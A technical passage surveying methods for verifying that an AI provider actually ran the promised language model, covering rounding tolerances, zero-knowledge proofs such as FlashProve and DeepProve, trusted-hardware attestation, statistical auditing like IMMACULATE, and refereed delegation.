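Anchuri and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.0001, based on their tests on the small iris network. This is probably too strict for a language model. Their Llama experiments used fp16, in which neighbouring numbers above 0.125 are more than 0.0001 apart, so an honest prover whose result differed by one rounding step would fail. The paper doesn't report how often honest runs on different GPUs would pass.

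The chance of a false rejection grows with the number of checks on a path, as it does with the number of fingerprints in a long response. The protocol for Llama-2-7B commits to 192 sets of activations. If a path involves 192 independent checks and each wrongly fails an honest prover 0.1% of the time, the prover fails about 17% of paths. To keep false rejections at 0.1% per path, each check could wrongly fail only about five times in a million.

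Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, set a separate tolerance for each operation. Their protocol, which settles disputes between a provider and a challenger, uses two kinds of limit. One comes from the theory of rounding. For a sum of n terms x_i, the error is at most about

n·u·Σ|x_i|,

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding step, or 2⁻²⁴ in fp32. For 4,096 terms whose sizes add up to 10, this allows an error of 0.0024. Rounding errors usually cancel in part, so a probabilistic version replaces n with 4√n. It allows only 0.00015 in this example and holds at least 99.93% of the time.

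Yao and colleagues based the other limit on measurements. They ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU, recorded the largest differences for each operation, and multiplied them by three. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. The measured limits produced no false rejections in tests with 1,000 honest inputs, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.3%.

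In other tests, an attacker made a small change in every operation, each within the limit, trying to change the model's next token. This never worked with the measured limits. It worked up to 2.4% of the time on Qwen3-8B with the probabilistic limits, depending on how unlikely the desired token was, and up to 12.6% of the time with the worst-case limits. These tests used fp32, and the lower-precision formats that most providers use would need looser limits.

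Exact equality is possible if the verifier can reproduce the prover's rounding. Cankaya's emulator does this on an ordinary processor for some models and GPUs, if the prover discloses its set-up. Another way is to replace the model with a fixed-point version, whose whole-number arithmetic gives the same result in any order, so an honest prover always passes. *Seal, Then Sample* does this, but the customer gets a noticeably different model. Its version of TinyLlama agreed with the floating-point original on the most likely next token at only about 85% of positions.

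### Time and proof size

The random-path protocol's main advantage is speed. Anchuri and colleagues used a computer with an RTX 3090 GPU to compare its speed with that of zkLLM, which proves every step cryptographically. Their timings are for Llama-2-7B and exclude inference.

| | One random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's time | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus 0.007 per opening | 388 seconds |
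| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Verifier's time | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

The proof for a path is about 19 times as large because it contains the actual values. The activations consist of one row of 4,096 four-byte numbers from each of the 192 sets, or 3.14 MB in total. Compression reduces them to 1.6 MB, and the Merkle digests add about 0.1 MB. Including the weights doubles the total. A complete check of an attention step would need more data, because its result also depends on the rows of earlier tokens.

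The protocol also reveals some of the model's weights with every path, which is a problem if the weights are secret. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that the prover could instead prove cryptographically that the checks along the path succeed, without revealing the values. They expect this to be faster than proving the entire computation, since a path contains only a small part of it.

Storage may be a bigger practical problem than time. The prover must be able to open any part of the trace until the challenge arrives. At 3.14 MB per token, the trace of a 2,000-token response is about 6.3 GB. The prover could discard the trace and recompute it when challenged, but only if it can reproduce its own rounding exactly, since any difference would change the Merkle root.

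## Proving every step: cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Checking a random path through a committed computation usually misses a single altered neuron. A succinct zero-knowledge proof catches it because every number in the computation contributes to the check. The verifier does little work and never sees the weights, but the prover needs far more computing power, and most systems work only for models that calculate in whole numbers.

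### What the prover claims to know

The verifier starts with a digest D of the weights, a prompt x and an output y. The prover claims to know weights W such that

digest(W) = D and F(W, x) = y,

where F is the exact calculation that the specification prescribes.

The prover must claim to know weights W that match the digest and produce the output. A claim that such weights merely exist would be worthless, because it would nearly always be true. A digest is about 32 bytes and a large model's weights are hundreds of gigabytes, so a vast number of different weights share each digest, and for almost any output, some of them would produce it. Nobody can find these alternative weights in practice, so a prover that knows a suitable W must have the committed weights.

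Most recent systems produce a zkSNARK, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Zero-knowledge" means the verifier learns nothing about the weights or activations beyond what the output reveals. "Succinct" means the proof is small and quick to check compared with the computation, and "non-interactive" means the prover sends a single message. An "argument" is a proof that is sound against provers with realistic computing power.

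This is full soundness, which Anchuri and colleagues left open for their random paths. A prover that runs a quantized copy, invents activations or alters a single neuron still can't prove a y that differs from F(W, x). If the quantized copy happens to output F(W, x), the proof can succeed, but the customer has received the right answer.

The proof links the answer to a digest of the model's weights, so someone still has to check that the digest belongs to the advertised model. An auditor can do this for an open model by recomputing the digest from the public weights. For a closed model, outside evaluators could test the model behind a digest, and customers could then confirm that they get the same model.

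### Turning a model into equations

The prover first writes the model's computation as equations between whole numbers. Matrix multiplications need no translation, since they consist of additions and multiplications. The equations hold modulo a prime p, so the computer keeps only remainders after division by p. The prime has to be large enough that different results don't get the same remainder. A sum of 4,096 products of signed 8-bit and 4-bit numbers has an absolute value of at most about 4.2 million, so a prime near two billion is more than large enough.

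Rounding takes more care. Suppose the model divides 1,000 by 64 and drops the remainder. The prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r that satisfy

1,000 = 64q + r, with 0 ≤ r < 64.

The correct values are q = 15 and r = 40. Without the limits on r, a cheater could claim q = 14 and r = 104, or pick any other quotient and adjust r to fit.

To enforce such limits, the prover shows that r appears in a fixed table of allowed values, here the numbers from 0 to 63. The same technique works for functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as the exponential in the attention step, if the table lists every allowed input with its output. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) builds its proofs for language models mainly from these table lookups and the sumcheck protocol described below.

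At temperature zero, the last step is to show that the output token has the highest logit. The prover subtracts every other logit from the output token's logit and shows that no difference is negative.

### Checking a matrix product at random

The verifier could confirm every equation by redoing the computation, but a random check takes much less work. The simplest example is a test for matrix products that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s.

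Take p = 97 and suppose the prover multiplies activations A by weights B:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The correct product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

A cheater claims 51 instead of 50. The verifier picks two random numbers from 0 to 96, say 3 and 10, and multiplies both sides by them:

1. B times (3, 10) is (75, 101), which becomes (75, 4) modulo 97.
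2. A times (75, 4) is (83, 241), which becomes (83, 47).
3. The claimed product times (3, 10) is (277, 639), which becomes (83, 57).

The second numbers differ, so the verifier rejects. With the correct product, step 3 would have given (83, 47).

The error probability follows from the size of p. Suppose a row of the claimed product is wrong by the amounts e₁, e₂, and so on, and at least one of them, eⱼ, isn't zero. The check misses the error only if

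e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ + … = 0 (modulo p),

where the r's are the verifier's random numbers. Whatever the other random numbers are, exactly one value of rⱼ makes this sum zero. The verifier picks that value with probability 1/p, so a wrong product passes at most one time in 97.

The check catches a single wrong entry as reliably as a thousand. One random path had at most a 0.024% chance of finding one altered neuron in a layer of 4,096, whereas the random combination includes every neuron and catches the error 99% of the time, even with this tiny prime. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to compute the product the ordinary way.

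### One round of sumcheck

Freivalds' test still requires the verifier to have both matrices. The sumcheck protocol removes this requirement by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about a few values at a random point.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, such as 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The activations here are 3 and 5, and the weights are 2 and 4. One round works as follows, again with p = 97:

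1. Each pair of numbers defines a straight line. The activations give a(x) = 3 + 2x, which is 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. The weights give b(x) = 2 + 2x.
2. The product of the lines is g(x) = 6 + 10x + 4x². An honest prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
3. A cheater who claims that the sum is 27 has to send a different polynomial, because g gives 26. It might send h(x) = 7 + 10x + 3x², since h(0) + h(1) = 7 + 20 = 27.
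4. The verifier picks a random x, say 10. The cheater's polynomial gives 407, or 19 modulo 97. The true lines give 23 × 22 = 506, or 21. The values differ, so the verifier rejects.

The cheater's polynomial agrees with the true one only where 1 − x² = 0, at x = 1 and x = 96, so the cheater escapes detection with probability 2/97, or about 2%. No other choice of h would do better, because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The error of one round is therefore at most d/p.

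Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds and has an error of at most 24/p. At the end, the verifier needs only one value of the activations' polynomial and one of the weights' polynomial, both at random points. The prover opens the weights' value against the published digest. It can open the activations' value against another commitment, or justify it with a sumcheck on the previous layer and continue layer by layer back to the prompt.

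A proof for a language model contains many of these protocols. Anthropic's FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks per inference, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026). If each had 30 rounds with polynomials of degree 2, the total error would be at most 2,000 × 30 × 2 / p = 120,000/p. For a prime p near 2³¹, that is about 1 in 18,000, which a cheater could beat by trying repeatedly. The verifier should therefore draw its random points from a much larger set, which would need about 2¹⁴⁵ members to bring this error down to 2⁻¹²⁸.

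The prover can then safely compute the random points itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far. A cheating prover would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to get points that miss its fault.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

Early proofs were too slow for any practical service. One system took about 90 hours to prove a single word from a model with 1.5 billion weights. In 2024, zkLLM cut this to between 1 and 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights. Gailly and colleagues argue that zkLLM focused on particular components, such as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, and didn't prove inference from end to end.

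DeepProve covers every generated token. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and verification takes 1–3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making proofs easier to assemble. It splits a model into standard operations, each with its own proof method, so that a designer can recombine them for a new architecture.

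Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates the system's parameters from secret random numbers and then destroys the secret. Anyone who kept a copy of the secret could forge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) avoids this requirement. FlashProve relies on the BLAKE2 hash function rather than on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break.

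Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve in November 2026, alongside Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights. An earlier open-source system, VerInf, had proved inference for the same model. The comparison below comes from 孙 (2026), *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a detailed Chinese account of FlashProve's technical report.

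| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that makes the proof | One DGX Spark, a desktop computer | One H100 and 24 processor cores |
| Tokens in the request | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Time to prove one request | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | About 19 MB |
| Time to check | 17.7 hours on 20 cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads |

The machines and the exact tasks differ, so FlashProve's method doesn't account for the whole gap in proving time. The gap in checking time matters more to a customer, because VerInf's proof takes longer to check than to make.

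FlashProve is even faster when it handles requests in batches, because the requests share part of the work of checking the weights. A batch of 24 takes 223 seconds, at about 110 tokens a second. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists 123 tokens a second for a batch of 64, but that size is unreliable on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, according to the software's guide.

The model's design also reduces the proving work. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends a token to one of 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share, so only about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights are used to compute a token. FlashProve's work is proportional to those 17 billion. It must also prove that the router picked the right expert, since a cheater could otherwise change the output by picking another. The proof keeps the choice of expert secret.

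Before serving anyone, the provider spends about 39 minutes preparing a commitment to the weights. This commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The customer downloads about 6.5 MB once and an 18.78 MB proof for each request. The proof takes about 18 kB per token, compared with 8 bytes for a TOPLOC fingerprint. But the customer needs neither the weights nor a GPU, and can check the proof in 21 seconds on a single processor thread.

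The main obstacle is the GPU time the provider needs to produce proofs. At 110 tokens a second, proving a million tokens takes about two and a half hours on an H100. 孙 compares this with the GPU time for *prefill* of the same requests on eight H100s running vLLM, and reports a ratio of about 72 for a batch of 24 and 94 when vLLM is at its highest tested load. News reports often describe this less specifically, as 70–95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. Generating text takes more GPU time than prefilling it. If the three-to-fivefold difference that Karvonen and colleagues report also holds for Maverick, proving a fully generated text would take roughly 14–31 times as much GPU time as generating it.

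Because proving is slow, the provider sends the answer first and the proof minutes later. A customer who acts on the answer at once, for example by running code that the model wrote, may do so before the verifier detects any tampering.

### Which tokens a proof covers

In FlashProve's main test, each proof checked one output token. 孙 reports that the proof confirms the token right after the prompt is the one the committed model scores highest. The figure of 110 tokens a second includes all the tokens the model processed, most of which are input, so it doesn't measure how fast FlashProve verifies answers.

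A second test checked every token of the reply, with no measurable increase in proving time. The speed was about 39 reply tokens a second, which implies around 360 reply tokens in each 1,024-token request if the batches took the same time as before.

The overhead is small because the prover runs the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one pass instead of repeating the generation. It proves that each reply token has the highest score, given everything before it. If the first token is right, and each later token is right given the earlier ones, the whole reply is right. DeepProve also certifies the finished sequence instead of the steps that generated it.

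If the model runs at temperature zero and the specification has a rule for ties, only one reply to a prompt passes. The provider therefore cannot produce a valid proof for a different reply that it wrote by hand, although it could produce a valid activation fingerprint for one. It could still have obtained the passing reply from another source.

The tests don't cover ordinary sampling. At temperature 1, a model often picks a token that doesn't have the highest score, and an honest provider couldn't prove a reply containing such a token under the rule above. A designer would have to add the seed and the sampling method to the equations, and fixing the seed would again leave only one valid reply.

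FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt, which is too short for long documents or conversations. Attestable, a company that launched in August 2026, announced a 16,000-token window for its proofs, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The company described its speed measurements as alpha results. Its system also converts the model's matrix multiplications to integers.

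### The cost to honest providers

Completeness is close to perfect for a provider that serves the integer model, because there is no rounding noise. An honest prover fails only if the software has a bug or a number exceeds its permitted range.

A provider that serves an ordinary floating-point model can't prove its own run, because its activations contain rounding errors that the integer equations don't allow. It can run the integer model afterwards and try to prove the same text, but the proof fails if the two models rank different tokens highest anywhere in the reply.

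Even small differences between the two models can prevent an honest provider from proving many of its replies. If the models agree on 99.9% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, they agree on every token of a 360-token reply about 70% of the time. The provider has no valid proof for the other 30%. With 99% agreement, it can prove fewer than 3% of its replies. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the integer TinyLlama's agreement was only about 85%.

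The verifier can't fix this by excusing missing proofs for, say, 30% of replies, because a dishonest provider could then cheat on that 30%. Random sampling of replies would have the same problem, because the verifier can't tell whether a proof is missing because of cheating or an honest failure.

The practical solution is to serve the integer model itself. The specification then names the integer version, and the customer has to decide whether it is good enough. FlashProve's developers converted a public 4-bit copy of Maverick to integers, so a customer who was promised the 16-bit original would be getting a different model, even if the proof were valid. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy for the models they converted, but that result may not hold for a different model with fewer bits.

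The provider also needs software that generates text quickly using exactly the arithmetic in the equations. FlashProve proved an integer model, but its speed comparison used an fp8 copy of Maverick as the baseline. A provider that switched to the integer model might serve customers faster or slower than that baseline.

Song's rounding tolerance avoids this change of model, but it gives up the protection that exact equations offer for every single token.

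### Machine-checked guarantees

A proof system relies on complicated mathematics and software, and a mistake in either could lead it to accept false answers. This is more of a concern for FlashProve because AI did much of the work on it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic's team wrote the key security guarantees in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof.

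The Lean proofs cover completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge. According to 杨, they make up about 95% of the project's files, or nearly 400 MB. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so people have to read only the definitions and the statements of the theorems.

A correct theorem about the wrong equations would not make the protocol sound. Suppose the formal description of rounding left out the condition r < 64. Lean could still confirm that a prover can't pass without satisfying the equations, but a cheating prover could satisfy them with any quotient, so the verifier would accept false outputs.

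Anthropic acknowledges this kind of gap. Pogorelec explains that FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and the code that runs, and that the team doesn't promise that they match. A person has to compare them, with the help of an interactive viewer the team provides.

How much a mismatch matters depends on where it is:

- The prover's code has no formal proof behind it. A fault there could make honest proofs fail or leak information about the weights, but it can't make a correct verifier accept a false answer.
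- A fault in the verifier's code can break soundness. FlashProve therefore has two verifiers. The team proved in Lean that the slower one accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The faster one, written in C++, has no such proof.
- A fault in the formal definition of the model affects both verifiers, since they would check the same wrong equations.

The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, which is reassuring for ordinary use, but a cheater would look for an unusual proof on which they disagree. A careful customer could use the C++ verifier for routine checks and run the Lean version before relying on an important answer.

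*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the proof company Succinct, describes a real mistake found by formal checking. Succinct's researchers had claimed that a protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, but a formal check in Lean showed that it was only statistically zero-knowledge, which is a weaker property, and only against a verifier that follows the rules. The mistake had gone unnoticed in 30 pages of dense mathematics. It concerned secrecy rather than soundness, but a soundness error could go unnoticed in the same way.

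Succinct's team also let Claude write proofs with little supervision, since Lean rejects incorrect ones, and had it put the English theorems beside the Lean versions for people to compare. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, similarly treats passing Lean as an important signal but advises readers to run further tests before trusting code written by an AI.

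### Trusted hardware

Hardware attestation replaces most of this mathematics with trust in a chip. The chip records which software a machine loaded and signs the record. The customer compares the record with a list of approved software.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the usual method, in which a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip, measures each stage as the machine starts. The TPM keeps a running digest R. When a new component loads, it replaces R with

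H(R, H(component)),

where H is a hash function. If the machine loads its firmware, operating system and serving software in turn, the final R depends on all three and on their order. A provider that alters the operating system gets a different R. The software that loads later can't restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input with a chosen hash.

The TPM then signs R. The customer should send a fresh random number for the TPM to include in its signed statement, or the provider could replay an old one. The customer also needs evidence that the answer came from the attested machine, because the provider could attest a machine running the promised model and answer from a different machine. To provide this evidence, the approved software can create a signing key that never leaves the protected machine, have the TPM include the matching public key in its statement, and sign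 each answer together with a digest of the prompt.

Honest providers pass easily because attestation compares files rather than activations, and the digest of the weights is the same on every GPU and for every batch size. Rounding noise and random sampling don't affect the check, and the provider can serve its ordinary floating-point model at nearly full speed.

When honest providers do fail, the cause is usually administrative. If a provider installs a security update for a driver, R changes, and every answer fails verification until the customer adds the new version to the approved list. Leaving old versions on the list avoids some of these failures, but it also lets a dishonest provider go back to a version with a known flaw.

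Attestation shows which program the machine loaded, but that program may still have bugs. Attestation would not have caught vLLM's missing template marker or Anthropic's faulty top-k step, because the machines were running software their operators had approved. A cryptographic proof would have caught them if its equations had included the correct version of those steps. A measurement at start-up also can't detect an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the running server.

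Which parts of the system the chip must measure depends on whether the goal is to keep data secret or to verify answers. Anthropic's design protects the secrecy of weights and customer data. A small trusted loader decrypts the data and runs calculations, while most of the serving software stays outside the trusted part and can change often. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed after review by several engineers. That can be enough to keep data secret whatever the rest of the software does. Verifying answers would also require measuring the software that applies the prompt template and chooses the tokens. Otherwise, the provider could change the input or output outside the protected part.

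Soundness then depends on the chip maker keeping its signing keys secret and certifying only genuine chips. It also requires that nobody tampered with the chip on its way to the data centre, that the build system produces the approved program from the code the engineers reviewed, and that nobody with access to the machine extracts its keys or alters its memory.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept here, because the provider often controls the machines. Anthropic says that methods for sharing encrypted memory between a server and its AI chips aren't well established yet, so for now it will rely on its compute providers to secure the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. That may be reasonable for a company protecting its own model from outsiders. But when a cloud company sells access to an open model on its own servers, the customer would be relying on the party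 it wants to check.

A designer can't measure in advance how often any of these assumptions will fail. If a provider extracts one valid signing key, it can sign a false statement for every answer it sends, and checking more answers won't expose the fraud. The customer is protected only after somebody discovers the theft and the chip maker revokes the key.

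## From one checked response to a whole service

A check that catches only 1% of cheated responses is nearly useless for judging a single answer, but it can expose a provider that cheats often because the verifier can repeat it on thousands of responses. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) build an auditing method on this idea. They aim to catch any provider that departs from the specification on at least a share *a* of its requests, and assume that *a* is at least 10%.

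### How many audits a verifier needs

Suppose the check detects a cheated response with probability d. A randomly chosen response then exposes the cheater with probability a·d, and N independent audits all miss with probability (1 − a·d)ᴺ. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk of missing the cheater, m, gives

N = ln(m) / ln(1 − a·d).

If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects 1% of cheated responses, each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider. A verifier that accepts a 5% risk of missing the cheater then needs N = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 audits. That number is the same whether the provider handles a million requests or a billion, because the formula doesn't include the size of the service.

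This calculation assumes that honest responses never fail. If the check wrongly rejects 0.1% of them, an honest provider can expect about three rejections in 3,000 audits and has a 95% chance of at least one. A verifier who convicted providers after a single rejection would therefore convict nearly all the honest ones.

The cheating provider collects about 5.7 rejections, of which 2.7 come from its honest responses. Convicting at eight rejections would wrongly convict an honest provider 1.2% of the time but catch the cheater only 22% of the time. Catching the cheater 95% of the time, with 1% wrongful convictions, takes about 28,000 audits. To keep the number of audits near 3,000, the false-rejection rate has to be far below a·d. In this example, both are 0.1%.

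Repeating an audit makes it more likely that an honest provider will be wrongly flagged. If a test wrongly flags an honest provider 1% of the time, a year of daily audits has a 97% chance of doing so at least once. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem in a test for providers that misreport how many tokens they used. The auditor updates a running score after every query and flags the provider if the score ever exceeds 1/α. For an honest provider, the expected score never rises above its starting value of 1, so the chance of ever being flagged is at most α, however long the audit lasts.

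In the example above, each rejection would multiply such a score by 1.9, and each pass would reduce it by about 0.09%. If providers were flagged when their score reached 20, an honest provider would have at most a 5% chance of ever being flagged, and the cheater would be flagged after roughly 9,400 audits on average.

When a provider cheats on only some requests, averaging over all requests dilutes the evidence. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tests for providers that inflate their token counts. It therefore adds up only the three most suspicious results out of 20. Each question can score at most two points and the auditor needs three, so one odd answer can't decide the outcome.

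### How IMMACULATE works

Guo and colleagues designed their method for models whose weights are secret:

1. The provider publishes a digest of a full-precision version of its model.
2. For every response, it records the logits behind each discrete decision, such as the choice of a token or of an expert, and sends the customer a digest of this record.
3. The auditor sends requests like any other customer and identifies itself only after it has the answer.
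4. The provider reruns the request on the full-precision model, forcing it to make the same decisions as the original run. It then proves that the recorded logits match the digest and lead to the returned text and token count, and reports how far they are from the full-precision logits.

Forcing the decisions keeps both runs on the same text. Guo and colleagues call the resulting list of distances, one for each decision, the logit distance distribution. One measure they use is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the full-precision model gives three tokens 56%, 31% and 13%, and the recorded logits give them 49%, 36% and 15%, the distance is 0.07.

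The distribution of distances depends on what the provider ran. The recorded logits are the exact logits of the provider's weights plus rounding errors. With the promised weights in bf16, the errors are small and nearly all distances are close to zero. Lower precision increases the errors, which widens the distribution and puts more distances in its tail. A different model has different exact logits, so the whole distribution shifts towards larger distances.

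The test flags a response if too many of its distances exceed a limit. Guo and colleagues tried it on four models, using questions on maths, trivia and general facts from three public collections. They counted responses generated in bf16 as honest and those generated in fp8 as cheating. The ranges in the last two columns cover the three collections.

| Promised model | Distances above 0.1, honest run | Distances above 0.1, fp8 copy | Distances above 0.1, smaller model | fp8 responses flagged | Smaller model's responses flagged |
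|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% (8B model) | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% (14B model) | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested | 2.0–5.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | Not tested | 3.0–10.3% | Not tested |

Large distances are 28 to 240 times as common in the fp8 copies as in honest runs, but the test flags few individual fp8 responses because its thresholds are set to make false rejections rare. Even the lowest detection rate, 1.3%, is above the 1% used in the 3,000-audit example.

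The method also covers providers that bill for hidden reasoning tokens they never generated. Guo and colleagues argue that this overbilling is mathematically a kind of model substitution, and they didn't test it separately.

Recording the logits reduces an honest provider's throughput by 0.3–1.0%. To save space, the provider can store only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The proof then measures the smallest change to the full-precision logits that would put those tokens on top. For example, if three tokens have logits 5, 3 and 2.9, and the provider lists the first and third as its top two, the smallest change is 0.1.

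The proof takes 400–900 times as long as ordinary inference. For a service with a billion requests a day, 3,000 daily audits at the lower figure would add about 0.1% to the total running time. For a provider with 100,000 requests a day, the same audits would take 12 times as long as serving its customers. The prototype runs the proof inside a protected area of an ordinary processor, so the auditor has to trust the processor's maker.

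Guo and colleagues suggest auditing 3,000 responses a day and rejecting the provider if the test flags four or more of them. They estimate that the test flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest responses, so an honest provider would fail on less than one day in ten million. If the test flags 1% of dishonest responses, a provider that cheats on 10% of requests would fail on about 35% of days. It would have about a 95% chance of failing at least once in a week, and about a two-in-a-million chance of passing every day for a month.

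The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an extrapolation from a curve that Guo and colleagues fitted to the tail of the honest scores. The test flagged none of the honest responses, but there were only thousands of them, and 3,000 without a failure would show only that the false-flag rate is probably below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, an honest provider would fail the four-flag rule on 35% of days, as often as the cheater in their example. All the tests ran on one type of GPU, so the honest scores probably varied less than they would across a large provider's machines.

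### When the assumptions fail

The formula works only if the provider can't tell audits from ordinary requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* also raises the risk that it can. If the provider recognizes half of the audits and answers them honestly, the verifier needs twice as many. In *IMMACULATE*, the auditor reveals itself after every response, so the provider can mark that account and answer it honestly from then on. The auditor would therefore need a steady supply of new accounts. Letting ordinary customers demand proofs for their own responses would avoid this, since any request could then lead to an audit.

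Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats to save money, and they exclude attacks that increase its costs. They argue that faking the recorded logits would then be pointless, because a provider with a cheap way to compute logits closer to the full-precision ones could use that method to serve customers instead.

The argument doesn't apply to a provider that wants a particular answer and is willing to spend compute to get it. In the paper's pseudocode, the provider chooses the random seed, so it could run the promised model and pick a seed that gives the short answer it wants. The recorded logits would be genuine, so the audit would find nothing wrong.

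The assumption that cheating is frequent matters most. The next table shows how many audits the verifier needs for a 95% chance of catching the provider, with no false rejections.

| Share of requests on which the provider cheats | Audits if the check detects 1% of cheated responses | Audits if it detects all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 28 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 3,000 |
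| One in a million | 300 million | 3 million |

As with text-only tests of mixed traffic, a better check can't make up for never seeing a cheated response.

Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day and alters only one answer, which advises someone whether to settle a lawsuit. An auditor who checks only its own requests has no chance of finding the altered answer. An auditor who sampled customers' responses at random would need to check 95% of them, with a perfect test, to have a 95% chance of finding it. The person who received the answer therefore needs a way to check a single response reliably. *IMMACULATE* would flag an fp8 answer at most about 10% of the time, so this customer needs an exact replay, a cryptographic proof or a second provider.

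### Two providers and a referee

In refereed delegation, the customer sends the same request to two providers. If their answers match, the customer accepts. If not, a referee with little computing power works out which provider is wrong. The customer always gets the correct answer if at least one provider is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of competing provers to Feige and colleagues in the 1980s. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum later developed protocols for outsourcing arbitrary computations in this way.

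The referee doesn't need to repeat the whole computation, because two runs that start with the same input and end with different outputs must have a first step at which they differ. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* includes a protocol that finds this step by bisection. Both providers list their activations in an agreed order, with every neuron after its parents, and commit to the list. Suppose there are 16 activations and the providers disagree about the last one:

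1. They open activation 8 and agree, so the first difference comes later.
2. They open activation 12 and disagree, so it lies between 9 and 12.
3. They open activation 10 and agree, so it is 11 or 12.
4. They open activation 11 and disagree, so it is 11.

The referee then recomputes activation 11 from its parents' values, which both providers accept, and from the relevant weights, which the providers reveal and the referee checks against the model's published digest. At most one provider's value can match the result.

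Two different runs might have the same value at activation 8 by chance, which would send the search in the wrong direction. To prevent this, each entry in the list also contains a digest of all earlier activations, so two entries match only if those activations match too.

Doubling the length of the computation adds one round. With the 786,432 activations per token that the random-path protocol records for Llama-2-7B, a dispute takes 20 rounds for one token and 31 for a 2,000-token response. A random path usually misses a single altered neuron, but the search catches it because the honest provider's list will differ at that neuron.

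*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to both training and inference. The search narrows the providers' disagreement to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, which the referee can repeat with about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Two honest providers must get identical bits, or the referee would rule against one of them over a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a software library that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. The library nearly doubled inference time for an 8-billion-weight Llama model in fp32 on an A100, so two providers together need about four times the computing time of one ordinary fp32 run.

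Yao and colleagues accept rounding differences instead. In their system, a result stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. After a challenge, the provider divides the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose outputs differ by more than the tolerance. They repeat this on that part until one operation remains. Dividing into at least 12 parts each time, rather than two, reduces the number of rounds from about 11 to about three.

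None of these protocols helps if both providers submit the same wrong answer, which can happen even if they don't conspire. If both save money by running the same fp8 copy with the same seed and deterministic software, their answers match and nobody calls the referee.

### VeriLLM's committees

*VeriLLM* replaces the second provider with a randomly chosen committee. Each machine in its network holds some of the model's layers. For each request, verifiable random numbers determine which machines generate the answer and which check it. The generating machines commit to the activations they pass on, and each verifier recomputes its own layers from these activations in a single prefill.

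A lazy verifier could skip the work and report that everything is fine. Each verifier therefore has to commit to its own activations and its verdict before it learns which positions it must open. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, compares the opened values with the provider's and takes the deposit of any verifier whose values don't match.

The committee decides by majority, but the design is meant to be safe even if only one verifier is honest. If the others approve a wrong result, the honest verifier can submit a zero-knowledge proof of the error, which the contract checks regardless of the vote. The paper's conclusion lists lightweight proofs of this kind as future work, so this safeguard is the least developed part of the system.

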